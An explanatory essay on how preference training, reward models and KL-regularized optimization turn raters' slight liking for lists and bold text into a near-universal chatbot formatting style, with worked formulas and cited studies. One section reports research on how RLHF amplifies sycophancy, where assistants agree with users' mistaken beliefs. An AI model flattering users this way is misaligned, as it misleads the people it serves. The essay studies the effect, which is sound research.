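# How small formatting preferences become a uniform chatbot style

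## The style in question and how an assistant is trained

Chat assistants are language models that companies have trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Assistants from different companies often format their answers in similar ways, with bulleted or numbered lists, bold labels, headers and sometimes emojis, even when the user typed a plain question and didn't ask for any formatting. An assistant's house style is this default formatting. Much of it seems to come from a late stage of training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.

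Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers that show what preference training can do. Both come from Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, its code and a saved copy from each training stage. The two copies that gave these answers have 70 billion parameters each and were trained from the same Llama 3.1 model from Meta. Both were asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The first copy, which had learned only from example answers, wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The second, which had also gone through preference training, wrote two paragraphs followed by a numbered list of five points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The lists have thirteen items in all, each with a bold label, and the whole answer is about twice as long as the first. Lambert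 remarks that the information is similar and that the preference training added "more structure, formatting, and of course length".

The extra length is a little surprising because the second copy went through length-controlled preference training, which is meant to keep a model from being rewarded just for writing more. That control still allowed plenty of lists.

Lambert picked this example to make a point, and it shows only one answer to one question. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that they built much of the preference data by comparing the first copy's answers with answers from other language models. The preference stage therefore exposed the model to other models' writing as well as to judgments of it, so the printed pair also can't show whether the writing or the judgments produced the lists.

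### What researchers count

Most features of this style are formatting in markdown, a notation that John Gruber published in 2004 in collaboration with Aaron Swartz. A writer types ordinary characters, such as two asterisks on each side of a word or a hyphen at the start of a line, and the chat window displays the word in bold or the line as a bullet point. A language model therefore generates a bullet as a token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which these models process text), and training can raise or lower the probability of that token as it can for any other.

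Studies of chatbot style count different features. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tracks seven patterns: length, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counts headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. The first paper reports the share of answers that contain a pattern and the second reports features per 1,000 words, so figures from the two kinds of study shouldn't be compared without some conversion. For example, the heavily formatted Tülu answer would count once for bold text under the first method, the same as an answer with a single bold word, while the second method would count every bold label.

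Lambert uses a looser word, "chattiness", for the growing length of answers and their heavy use of markdown, emojis and bullets. The term suits a textbook, but an experiment has to separate length from formatting, because formatted answers are often longer and a rater who picks one may like the length, the lists or neither.

Assistants that share a common house style can still be told apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on several models' answers to the same prompts that identified which model wrote a text with high accuracy. Markdown formatting was a moderate part of what distinguished the models. Assistants can all use lists and bold labels but in different amounts.

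The style also isn't simply a defect. Lambert argues that preference training shouldn't be dismissed as "just style transfer", because presentation is a large part of what readers value in any text. His example is Llama 3 Instruct, which did extremely well on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. He says people attributed this to a more fun personality and to answers more succinct than other models' at the time. If that is right, preference training doesn't have to lead to long lists, and an explanation of the house style has to include why it so often does.

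### From web text to example answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a neural network until it predicts each next token well in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way is likely given the text so far, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions of the same sort.

Lists and headers enter the model through its training text. Freeburg points out that GitHub and Stack Overflow store their prose in markdown, that Reddit long did the same, and that The Pile, a widely used 800-gigabyte training collection, draws on GitHub and Stack Exchange. Developers also filter web text for quality, and the filters tend to favour documentation and technical writing, which normally use markdown. The argument is plausible, but, as Freeburg acknowledges, nobody has published the share of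 markdown in these collections.

A small experiment supports it. Freeburg tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the "instruct" version, which Meta had trained further into an assistant, on ten essay topics at roughly 1,000 words each. The base model produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, and the instruct version produced 5 in 9,241. So a model trained without any preference labels was already writing headings and bullets. But Meta's further training reduced the formatting, the opposite of what happened in Lambert's pair.

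These numbers are weak evidence because they come from only ten essays, a form in which few readers want bullets. The counts also vary considerably between set-ups. In Freeburg's larger comparison of twelve models, the same instruct version produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, against roughly 0.5 here. Freeburg thinks pretraining creates a tendency and later training determines how much of it remains. This explanation is hard to refute because it is compatible with either a rise or a fall. Freeburg, whose main subject is the em dash, concedes this problem there and says a proper test would need models pretrained on text with very little markdown, which nobody has available for a controlled comparison. It is reasonably safe to say that a model can produce lists before anyone has expressed a preference for them.

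Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the base model to reproduce each answer token by token. The resulting model responds to a request instead of continuing it. The training treats layout and wording alike, so if the example answers use bullets, the model learns to use them too.

Who writes the examples therefore matters. People wrote them at first. According to Lambert, stronger language models now write better example answers at scale than most people can, and synthetic data (training text written by a model) has largely replaced human-written data at this stage. The datasets have also grown, from 52,000 examples in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to more than a million in Tülu 3. An assistant can pick up formatting from these examples without any preference label, so anyone who attributes its formatting to preferences has to account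 for the examples too.

### From comparisons to a score

After SFT, the developers gather preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. The labels may come from people, as in a set of about 55,000 real conversations from the Arena site, where users voted for one of two answers. They may also come from a model judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater. UltraFeedback, a well-known set of this kind, contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from four different models. GPT-4 assessed the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

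The label holds very little information. If the winning answer was both more accurate and better laid out, the label doesn't record whether accuracy or layout made it win.

A reward model learns from these pairs to give any single answer a score. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs one number. A prompt and an answer go in, and the reward comes out. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has some positive strength p and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert shows how this becomes the formula used in training. One writes each strength as e raised to a reward r, divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A, and gets

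P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, which is called the preference margin. At a margin of zero, the probability is one half. At a margin of 0.2, it is about 55%, so the better-scored answer should win about 55 of a hundred such comparisons. Only the difference matters, since adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

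The margin is also called the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. For 55% against 45%, the logarithm of 55/45 is again 0.2. Log-odds are convenient because separate advantages can be added. If accuracy adds 1.0 to an answer's margin and layout adds 0.2, the total is 1.2, provided the reward model scores the two independently.

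Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the winner, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation. It simplifies by giving each answer a single strength, as if all raters had the same taste. Zhang and colleagues add that a small group of raters often stands in for a much larger public.

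The margin is easy to confuse with the skew rate. To measure the skew rate, a judge compares pairs of answers that are identical except that one has a certain feature. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the judge favours the version with the feature, by however little. It shows how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. If a reward model always scores bold text 0.001 higher, its skew rate for bold text is 100%, yet the predicted preference is barely above one half.

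### From a score to a habit

In the last step the developers use the score to change the assistant itself. The model under training is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

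KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a policy that moves far from the reference to increase its reward may earn high scores for answers people wouldn't choose. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so allows stronger optimization. In their own training runs, Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.1 with one method and started at 0.01 with another.

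Developers can do the optimizing in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, repeatedly generates answers from the policy (the model being trained), scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. As Lambert explains, it replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, so the policy learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the reference did. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model.

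Tülu 3's developers used DPO for the preference stage, then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only verifiably correct answers, but Lambert's formatted example comes from the version of the model saved before that round.

Zhang and colleagues argue that all these methods share a weakness. Changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content, so if the reward model gives higher scores for both, training can raise the score through format first. They consider this a problem even if the reward model correctly reflects a human preference for format, because training can still push the formatting much further than the raters would.

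A finished assistant's outputs can also help train the next assistant. Distillation, in the everyday sense, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the older, narrower technical sense, the student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would show it only the token the teacher wrote. Either way, the student learns the teacher's layout along with its content, because headings and bullets are made of tokens too.

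The case that small preferences produced the common chatbot style depends on a chain of four causes. Raters, whether human or model, have to prefer the more structured answer, at least slightly, when the content is equal. Reward models trained on their choices have to score structured answers consistently higher. Optimization then has to amplify the preference, so that the use of lists and bold labels rises out of proportion to how strongly raters prefer them. Finally, distillation and synthetic data have to spread the habit to other models, including some whose developers never collected a preference for bullets.

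## From a rater's slight preference to a reward model's firm rule

### How far people lean toward structure

People who compare two answers tend to pick the structured one, though far from always. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many of the leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

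The 65.5% figure describes answers as they were written, so some structured answers may have won because they were also better. Some questions call for a list, and the published figure doesn't separate those from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues counted formatting in four much larger sets of comparisons. RLHFlow's collection pools about 700,000 pairs from many open datasets, and the Arena set records users' votes. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The table gives the share of preferred and rejected answers that contained each feature.

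| Comparisons | Judge | Bold, preferred / rejected | Lists, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | mixed | 2.40% / 1.74% | 14.99% / 10.77% |
| Arena | users | 7.61% / 4.54% | 38.84% / 31.67% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.76% / 16.78% | 61.73% / 49.96% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.15% / 2.62% | 34.52% / 27.88% |

Preferred answers had bold text and lists more often than rejected ones in all four sets. These shares aren't win rates, because in many pairs both answers have a list or neither does. In the Arena set, the gap for lists is 7.17 percentage points. That is the share of pairs where only the preferred answer had a list, minus the share where only the rejected one did. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs had a list in only one answer. If a quarter of them did, the answer with the list won about 64% of those pairs, and if half did, about 57%. Either would be roughly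 in line with the Skywork figure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favors these features more than people do. Their best evidence is AlpacaEval, where the gap for bold text is 26 points, against 3 for Arena's users. But GPT-4 and the users judged different answers. In AlpacaEval, 258 models competed against the same GPT-4 answers, so if the better models also used more bold text, even a judge indifferent to bold would produce a gap. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was also the judge, the gap for lists is slightly smaller than among Arena's users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favored lists less there because it had to score qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately.

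None of these counts hold the quality of the answers constant. LMSYS, the group behind Arena at the time, tried to do so statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model that produces Arena's ranking:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + the sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

For each feature, the style difference is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and very little between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalizes the result so that the coefficients can be compared. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted a new version that added emojis and emotional tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

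| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, formatting and length | 2025, with emojis and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | not included | not included | −0.0039 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of the normalized difference. By the 2025 figures, one more unit of lists would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 50.5%. One more unit of headers, lists and bold text together would raise it to 51.6%, and one more unit of length alone to 55.9%. Emojis had almost no effect.

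The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression controlled for length, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. But breaking an explanation into bullets can make it longer, in which case controlling for length would also remove part of the lists' own effect. The ratio also gives the same value to an answer with one bullet and an answer with twenty when the competing answer has none, so these coefficients can't show whether voters like the twentieth bullet as much as the first.

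Effects this small still change rankings. When LMSYS added formatting to a regression that already controlled for length, GPT-4o-mini fell from 8th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 10th. An informal blog post, *chatbot arena analysis*, gives a rough idea of how well style predicts votes overall. Using eleven simple features, including length and tone, it predicted the winners of about 98,000 newer Arena votes with an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

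Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a more natural setting, in which people compared two answers during their own conversations. They too tended to favour longer answers with more markdown. OpenAI's o3, which didn't consistently format its answers in markdown, ranked 9th but rose to 5th when the regression controlled for markdown alone.

Scale AI's users also tended to favour the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but it admits that something missing from the regression could explain this result and those for length and formatting. People probably don't enjoy waiting, so a positive coefficient for formatting shouldn't be read as a direct measure of how much people enjoy formatting either.

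### How a lean turns into a rule

A reward model can turn a modest human preference into a very consistent one without making any mistake. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use a list, and choose the list with frequency q. The reward model gives the list version a margin m over the plain version. With σ for the logistic function, the average training penalty on these pairs is

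−q ln σ(m) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(m))

The slope of this penalty with respect to m is σ(m) − q, so the penalty is lowest when the reward model's predicted preference, σ(m), equals the raters' actual frequency, q. The margin m is then ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.2 if raters choose lists 55% of the time and 0.64 if they choose them 65.5% of the time.

The reward model has now learned the raters' preference accurately. But the two responses in a matched pair have the same content, so their scores differ only by the bonus for the list. The reward model therefore scores the list higher in every pair, a skew rate of 100%, even when it predicts that raters prefer the list only 55% of the time. The raters' preferences varied by person or by question, whereas the reward model adds the same 0.2 each time.

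In real reward models, the bonus varies with the answer. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so that about 89% of them are above zero. If both numbers are ten times larger, the share above zero is still about 89%, but the predicted preference at the average margin rises from 55% to 88%. A skew rate of around 90% can therefore reflect either a mild preference or an overwhelming one.

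Zhang and colleagues say that an unbiased reward model should have a win rate close to 50% on matched pairs. That is right if formatting should have no value. But if people slightly prefer lists, a reward model that reflects their preference will have a win rate well above 50%, and whether it exaggerates that preference depends on the size of its margins.

### What judges favour when only the formatting differs

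To test judges directly, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven small open models to prompts from Arena. For each feature, they built 200 pairs, each consisting of an answer that contained the feature and the same answer with the feature removed. The table shows how often each judge favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | How it compares answers | Bold | Lists |
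|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | general chat model used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | language model trained as a critic | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model | trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley-Terry reward model | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | combines scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% |
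| Zephyr-Beta | log-ratio from a DPO-trained model | 37.5% | 50% |

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, most of them nearly every time. The seventh, Zephyr, leaned towards text without bold. The results for lists are more mixed. They are also less certain, because the main figures for two judges don't match the detailed counts of wins, ties and losses. The counts work out at 71% for GPT-4 Turbo instead of 75.75%, and at 82% for Zephyr instead of 50%.

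Ties make the percentages harder to compare. In the detailed counts, GPT-4 Turbo rated 53% of the list pairs as ties, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in only 2.5%. The reward models that score each answer numerically recorded no ties, because two scores are almost never identical and even a tiny difference counts as a win. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore choose the list in a lower percentage of all pairs than a reward model, yet favor it more strongly in the pairs where it made a choice.

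FsfairX is the most useful case because Zhang and colleagues also counted the formatting in its training data, the RLHFlow collection. Bold text appeared in 2.40% of the preferred answers and 1.74% of the rejected ones, and the reward model favoured bold in 95.5% of matched pairs. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, and the model favoured the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs. Its preferences matched the direction of the difference in the data for all six features tested, including exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Differences of less than one percentage point in the data went with very consistent preferences in the reward model.

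The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where bold text was a little more common in preferred answers, yet it usually scored the version without bold higher. Exclamation marks were slightly rarer in UltraFeedback's preferred answers, but Zephyr scored the version with them higher in 72% of pairs. The labels in a dataset evidently aren't the only influence on a judge. Zephyr's score, which measures how far DPO changed an answer's probability, may also behave differently from an ordinary reward.

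Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar test on four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. They had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Arena, then rewrite each answer to be more structured while changing nothing else. A second rewrite took the structure out again. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and an original, helps cancel any side effects of rewriting. On average, the reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. However, the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the pairs may not have differed as intended.

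Both tests measured skew rates. Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded only whether the structured version scored higher, although they also print the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues used a close variant of the skew rate that gives half credit for ties. So neither 89.5% figure shows that lists or bold text add many points of reward. In the human data, the 65.5% is a frequency of choice, which can be converted into average log-odds, and the Arena coefficients are already in log-odds.

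Zhang and colleagues provide a little evidence of how strong the preference for formatting can be. They give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A once A had better formatting. One question asked for the length of a building's shadow. Both answers were correct, and B was only somewhat more rigorous. The other asked what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be, and B drew on religious and literary sources while A offered invented scenarios. These two chosen examples show that formatting can outweigh a difference in quality, but they can't show how often this happens.

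The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested alongside the reward models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are no longer new. By April 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The exact percentages may not carry over to newer judges, but the argument about margins and consistency doesn't depend on a particular model.

### How few pairs it takes

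The comparison between FsfairX and its training data shows only a correlation, but Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed the data. They started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose two answers had clearly different scores, removed samples containing the feature under test, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

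| Share of added pairs | Bold win rate | Lists win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the full 71,600 pairs, about 100 pairs (0.14%) were enough to raise the win rate for lists by 20 points. Increasing the share to 1.40% added only another 8 points. For bold text, most of the increase came between 0.35% and 0.70% (about 500 pairs).

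The training formula helps explain why so few pairs have such a large effect. The push that a pair gives to the margin equals one minus the probability the reward model already assigns to the winner. When two answers have the same content and the reward model does not yet favor or penalize lists, that probability is 0.5, so the push is also 0.5. When the better answer already has a margin of 3, the push is only about 0.05. An added pair therefore gives a strong push at first, and since its two texts are identical except for the list, training can only change the margin by changing how the reward model scores the list.

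The experiment also made the preference easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. The added pairs all favoured the feature, so the preference was unanimous rather than slight. Zhang and colleagues had removed the feature from the rest of the data, which left no examples that might have taught the opposite. In a real dataset, some plain answers beat lists, and those pairs reduce the margin. The test shows that a reward model needs very few consistent examples to learn a formatting preference, but not how strong a preference it would learn from raters who choose lists 55% or 65% of the time.

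With the formatted samples removed and no pairs added, the reward model still favoured bold in 57.5% of cases (115 of 200 pairs), which Zhang and colleagues call a significant bias. That is only about two standard errors above an even split, so it could be partly chance. The preference could also come from the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The researchers later used several of these reward models to train assistants, which produced more lists and bold text.

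### Do readers want the lists?

A reward model that favours structure may accurately reflect what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of the matched pairs given to the reward models, and took the majority vote. For structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases (12.6% by another figure in the paper), the lowest rate among the five features studied. For vagueness and jargon, the rate was above 50%. The majority also favoured the structured version about as often as the reward models did.

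These people didn't favor every feature that reward models favor. When the longer version of an answer merely said the same thing in more words, the majority chose it only 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. This makes their preference for structure more credible. It also suggests that longer answers do so well on Arena partly because they often contain more information.

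These results fit Lambert's view that style is part of an answer's value. Besides Llama 3 Instruct, he cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer on average, and he thinks the extra length helped the people rating them. Lists can plausibly help too. Someone following a recipe or comparing three phone plans may well find the answer faster in a list than in a paragraph.

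Majority votes hide how often the human raters disagreed, much as a skew rate hides the size of a margin. The paper reports an agreement rate of 80.7% for structure, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This implies that all three raters agreed in only about 42% of the pairs that had a clear majority, and that one voted differently in the rest.

The raters' situation was also unusual, because the instructions asked them to pay "close attention to the content and formatting of the responses" and the two versions differed in little besides formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable, since the link between structure and human choices was much stronger in these pairs than in the Skywork training data. Lambert says longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and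 lists may benefit from the same impression.

People who use an assistant every day read many of its answers, and they read them to get something done. Each rater in the structure test could judge at most three pairs, so nobody in it read a long series of lists. Scale AI's users are closer to ordinary readers, because they asked their own questions and some had probably already seen several formatted answers. They still leaned toward formatting, but about 60% of them made three or fewer comparisons, and they too were choosing between two answers placed side by side. Neither study measured whether people understood more, found what they needed sooner or remembered it later.

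People may prefer a list in most single comparisons and still tire of an assistant that always writes one. The Skywork figures are consistent with this, since raters chose the unstructured answer in 34.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure. A good assistant would try to work out which questions people prefer answered without structure. A reward model with a fixed bonus for lists gives it little incentive to do so. The reward model also scores each prompt and answer separately, so a list in the hundredth conversation earns the same bonus as a list in the first.

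## Why optimization turns a slight preference into a near-constant habit

When a reward model gives every list a small bonus, how often the finished assistant uses lists depends on the size of that bonus, how often the starting model used them, and how strongly training favours high scores. One can calculate the effect of the bonus because the training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution.

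### The best policy under a KL penalty

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of this solution, which they credit to the paper that introduced DPO. Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability of giving it, and r(y) its reward. Dividing the whole objective by β doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves the average, over the policy's own answers, of

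r(y)/β − ln π(y) + ln π_ref(y)

The first and last terms combine into the logarithm of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). These products don't usually add up to one, so the proof divides each by their sum, Z, to get a proper probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals ln Z − KL(π, π\*). Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is π\*.

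In this policy, each answer keeps its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When one compares two answers, Z cancels:

odds under the best policy = starting odds × e^(margin/β)

Small margins matter because they are divided by β. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.2 has the effect of a margin of 2.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result in terms of raters. Suppose a share p of them prefers one answer to another. The fitted margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), so e^(margin/β) equals p / (1 − p) raised to the power 1/β. The probability of the preferred answer is then proportional to

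π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

and the other answer's probability follows the same rule with 1 − p in place of p. The result covers both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model, because the two have the same best policy.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The researchers point out that the same can happen with choices nobody cares much about, such as which of two synonyms to use. At the same β, a 55–45 split between synonyms that started out equally likely would give the preferred one 88% of the uses.

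They also asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, and it kept reusing the same name and gender for the doctor and the same family relationship. Training with an altered objective gave more varied stories, which suggests that the original objective was at least partly responsible. The example concerns wording and plot, though, not formatting.

### A slight preference for lists

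Suppose the SFT model uses a list in 20% of its answers. As in the earlier example, raters choose the answer with a list 55% of the time when the content is the same, so the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any answer with a list.

Because the bonus is always the same, we can treat all answers with lists as one outcome and all plain answers as the other. The starting odds of a list are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At β = 0.1, optimization multiplies these odds by (55/45)^10, or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.86, so lists appear in 65% of answers. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and the share rises to 93%.

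The table repeats the calculation for other preferences, always starting from lists in 20% of answers.

| Raters who choose the list | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20.6% | 27.2% | 35.8% | 93.2% |
| 55% | 23.4% | 65.0% | 93.3% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 27.3% | 93.5% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 65.5% | 32.2% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A 55% preference at β = 0.1 more than triples the use of lists, but about a third of answers are still plain. A near-constant habit requires either a smaller β or a stronger preference. The 65.5% preference in the last row, from the Skywork data, raises the share of answers with lists above 99% at β = 0.1, but that figure may overstate the preference for lists alone.

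Small differences in raters' preference for lists lead to large differences in how often lists appear. At β = 0.1, lists appear in half of all answers when 53.5% of raters prefer them, in 90% when about 59% do, and in 99% when 64.5% do. Available measurements of people's preference for lists aren't precise enough to determine where in this range it falls.

A policy that matched the raters' proportions would use lists in 55% of answers. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference matching" and show that the standard objective doesn't generally produce it. It does when β = 1 and the starting model gives every possible answer the same probability, which no real language model does. In the worked example, β = 1 produces lists only 23% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy close to a starting model that seldom used them. The objective can therefore leave a popular format underused, but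 with the smaller values of β that developers normally choose, the majority's preference tends to dominate.

Users may not be better off if an assistant matches how often it writes lists to the share of readers who want them. If 55% of readers always want a list, 45% never do, and the assistant can't tell them apart, always writing lists satisfies 55% of them. Writing lists at random in 55% of answers satisfies 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. Always writing lists is therefore the better policy if the aim is to please as many readers as possible with each answer. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving the majority extra weight can help when disagreement among raters is mostly noise. In the preference data they used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Amplifying the majority preference does more harm when the disagreement is real, for example when the same person wants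 a list for a recipe and a paragraph for advice.

### Which features rise and which fall

The worked example gives every list the same bonus. A more general result comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who study why assistants agree with users' mistaken beliefs more often after preference training. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their theorem applies to any bounded quantity g that one can measure in an answer. For formatting, g could be 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 otherwise, or it could be the number of bullets. In their paper β stands for the strength of optimization, the inverse of its meaning here. After conversion the theorem reads

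average g under the best policy − average g under the starting model = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have a larger exponentiated reward, e^(r/β). Since Z is always positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change simplifies to

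s(1 − s) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where s is the starting share of answers with the feature, M₁ is the average exponentiated reward of those answers, and M₀ is the same average for the rest. To recover the worked example, set the reward of every plain answer to 0. Then M₀ is 1, M₁ is 7.44, and Z is 0.2 × 7.44 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.29. The change is 0.16 × 6.44 / 2.29, which is 0.45, and it takes lists from 20% to 65% as before.

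Shapira and colleagues tested the idea only on sycophancy, so applying it to formatting is an inference, although the mathematics is the same. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, even though a different model had written the answers used to measure the scores. The test supports the predicted direction of change but provides little evidence of how large the change would be for lists.

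The theorem implies that a formatting feature can spread without being rewarded itself. Suppose headers get no bonus, but the starting model uses them in half of its list answers and a tenth of its plain ones. At first, 18% of all answers have headers. If optimization raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 65% and changes nothing else, the share with headers rises to 36% because headers tend to accompany lists. Bullets, bold labels and headers could therefore become common together even if raters liked only one of the three.

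Shapira and colleagues also derive how fast a feature grows as optimization gets stronger. For a fixed bonus, the share rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the bonus times s(1 − s), where s is now the current share. Growth is therefore slow while lists are rare, fastest when half the answers have them, and slow again near 100%. A developer who gradually strengthens optimization might see little change in formatting for a while and then a rapid rise.

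### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling has a limit that the KL calculation lacks. It only chooses among answers the model has already produced, so it can't return a list unless at least one of the n answers contains one. If the model uses lists in a share q of its answers, the chance that all n are plain is (1 − q)^n. The share of selected answers with lists can therefore be at most

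1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is 20%, this ceiling is 59% with 4 samples, 83% with 8 and 97% with 16. Slocum and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts solves a maths problem. The share can go higher only if developers train the model on the selected answers and then select again, because that training raises q.

Best-of-16 would reach the ceiling only if every list outscored every plain answer, and a slight bonus is far too small for that. Suppose scores for a prompt vary with content along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a list adds 0.2. Differences in content among the 16 sampled answers would then usually outweigh the bonus, so best-of-16 would raise the share of lists only from 20% to about 26%.

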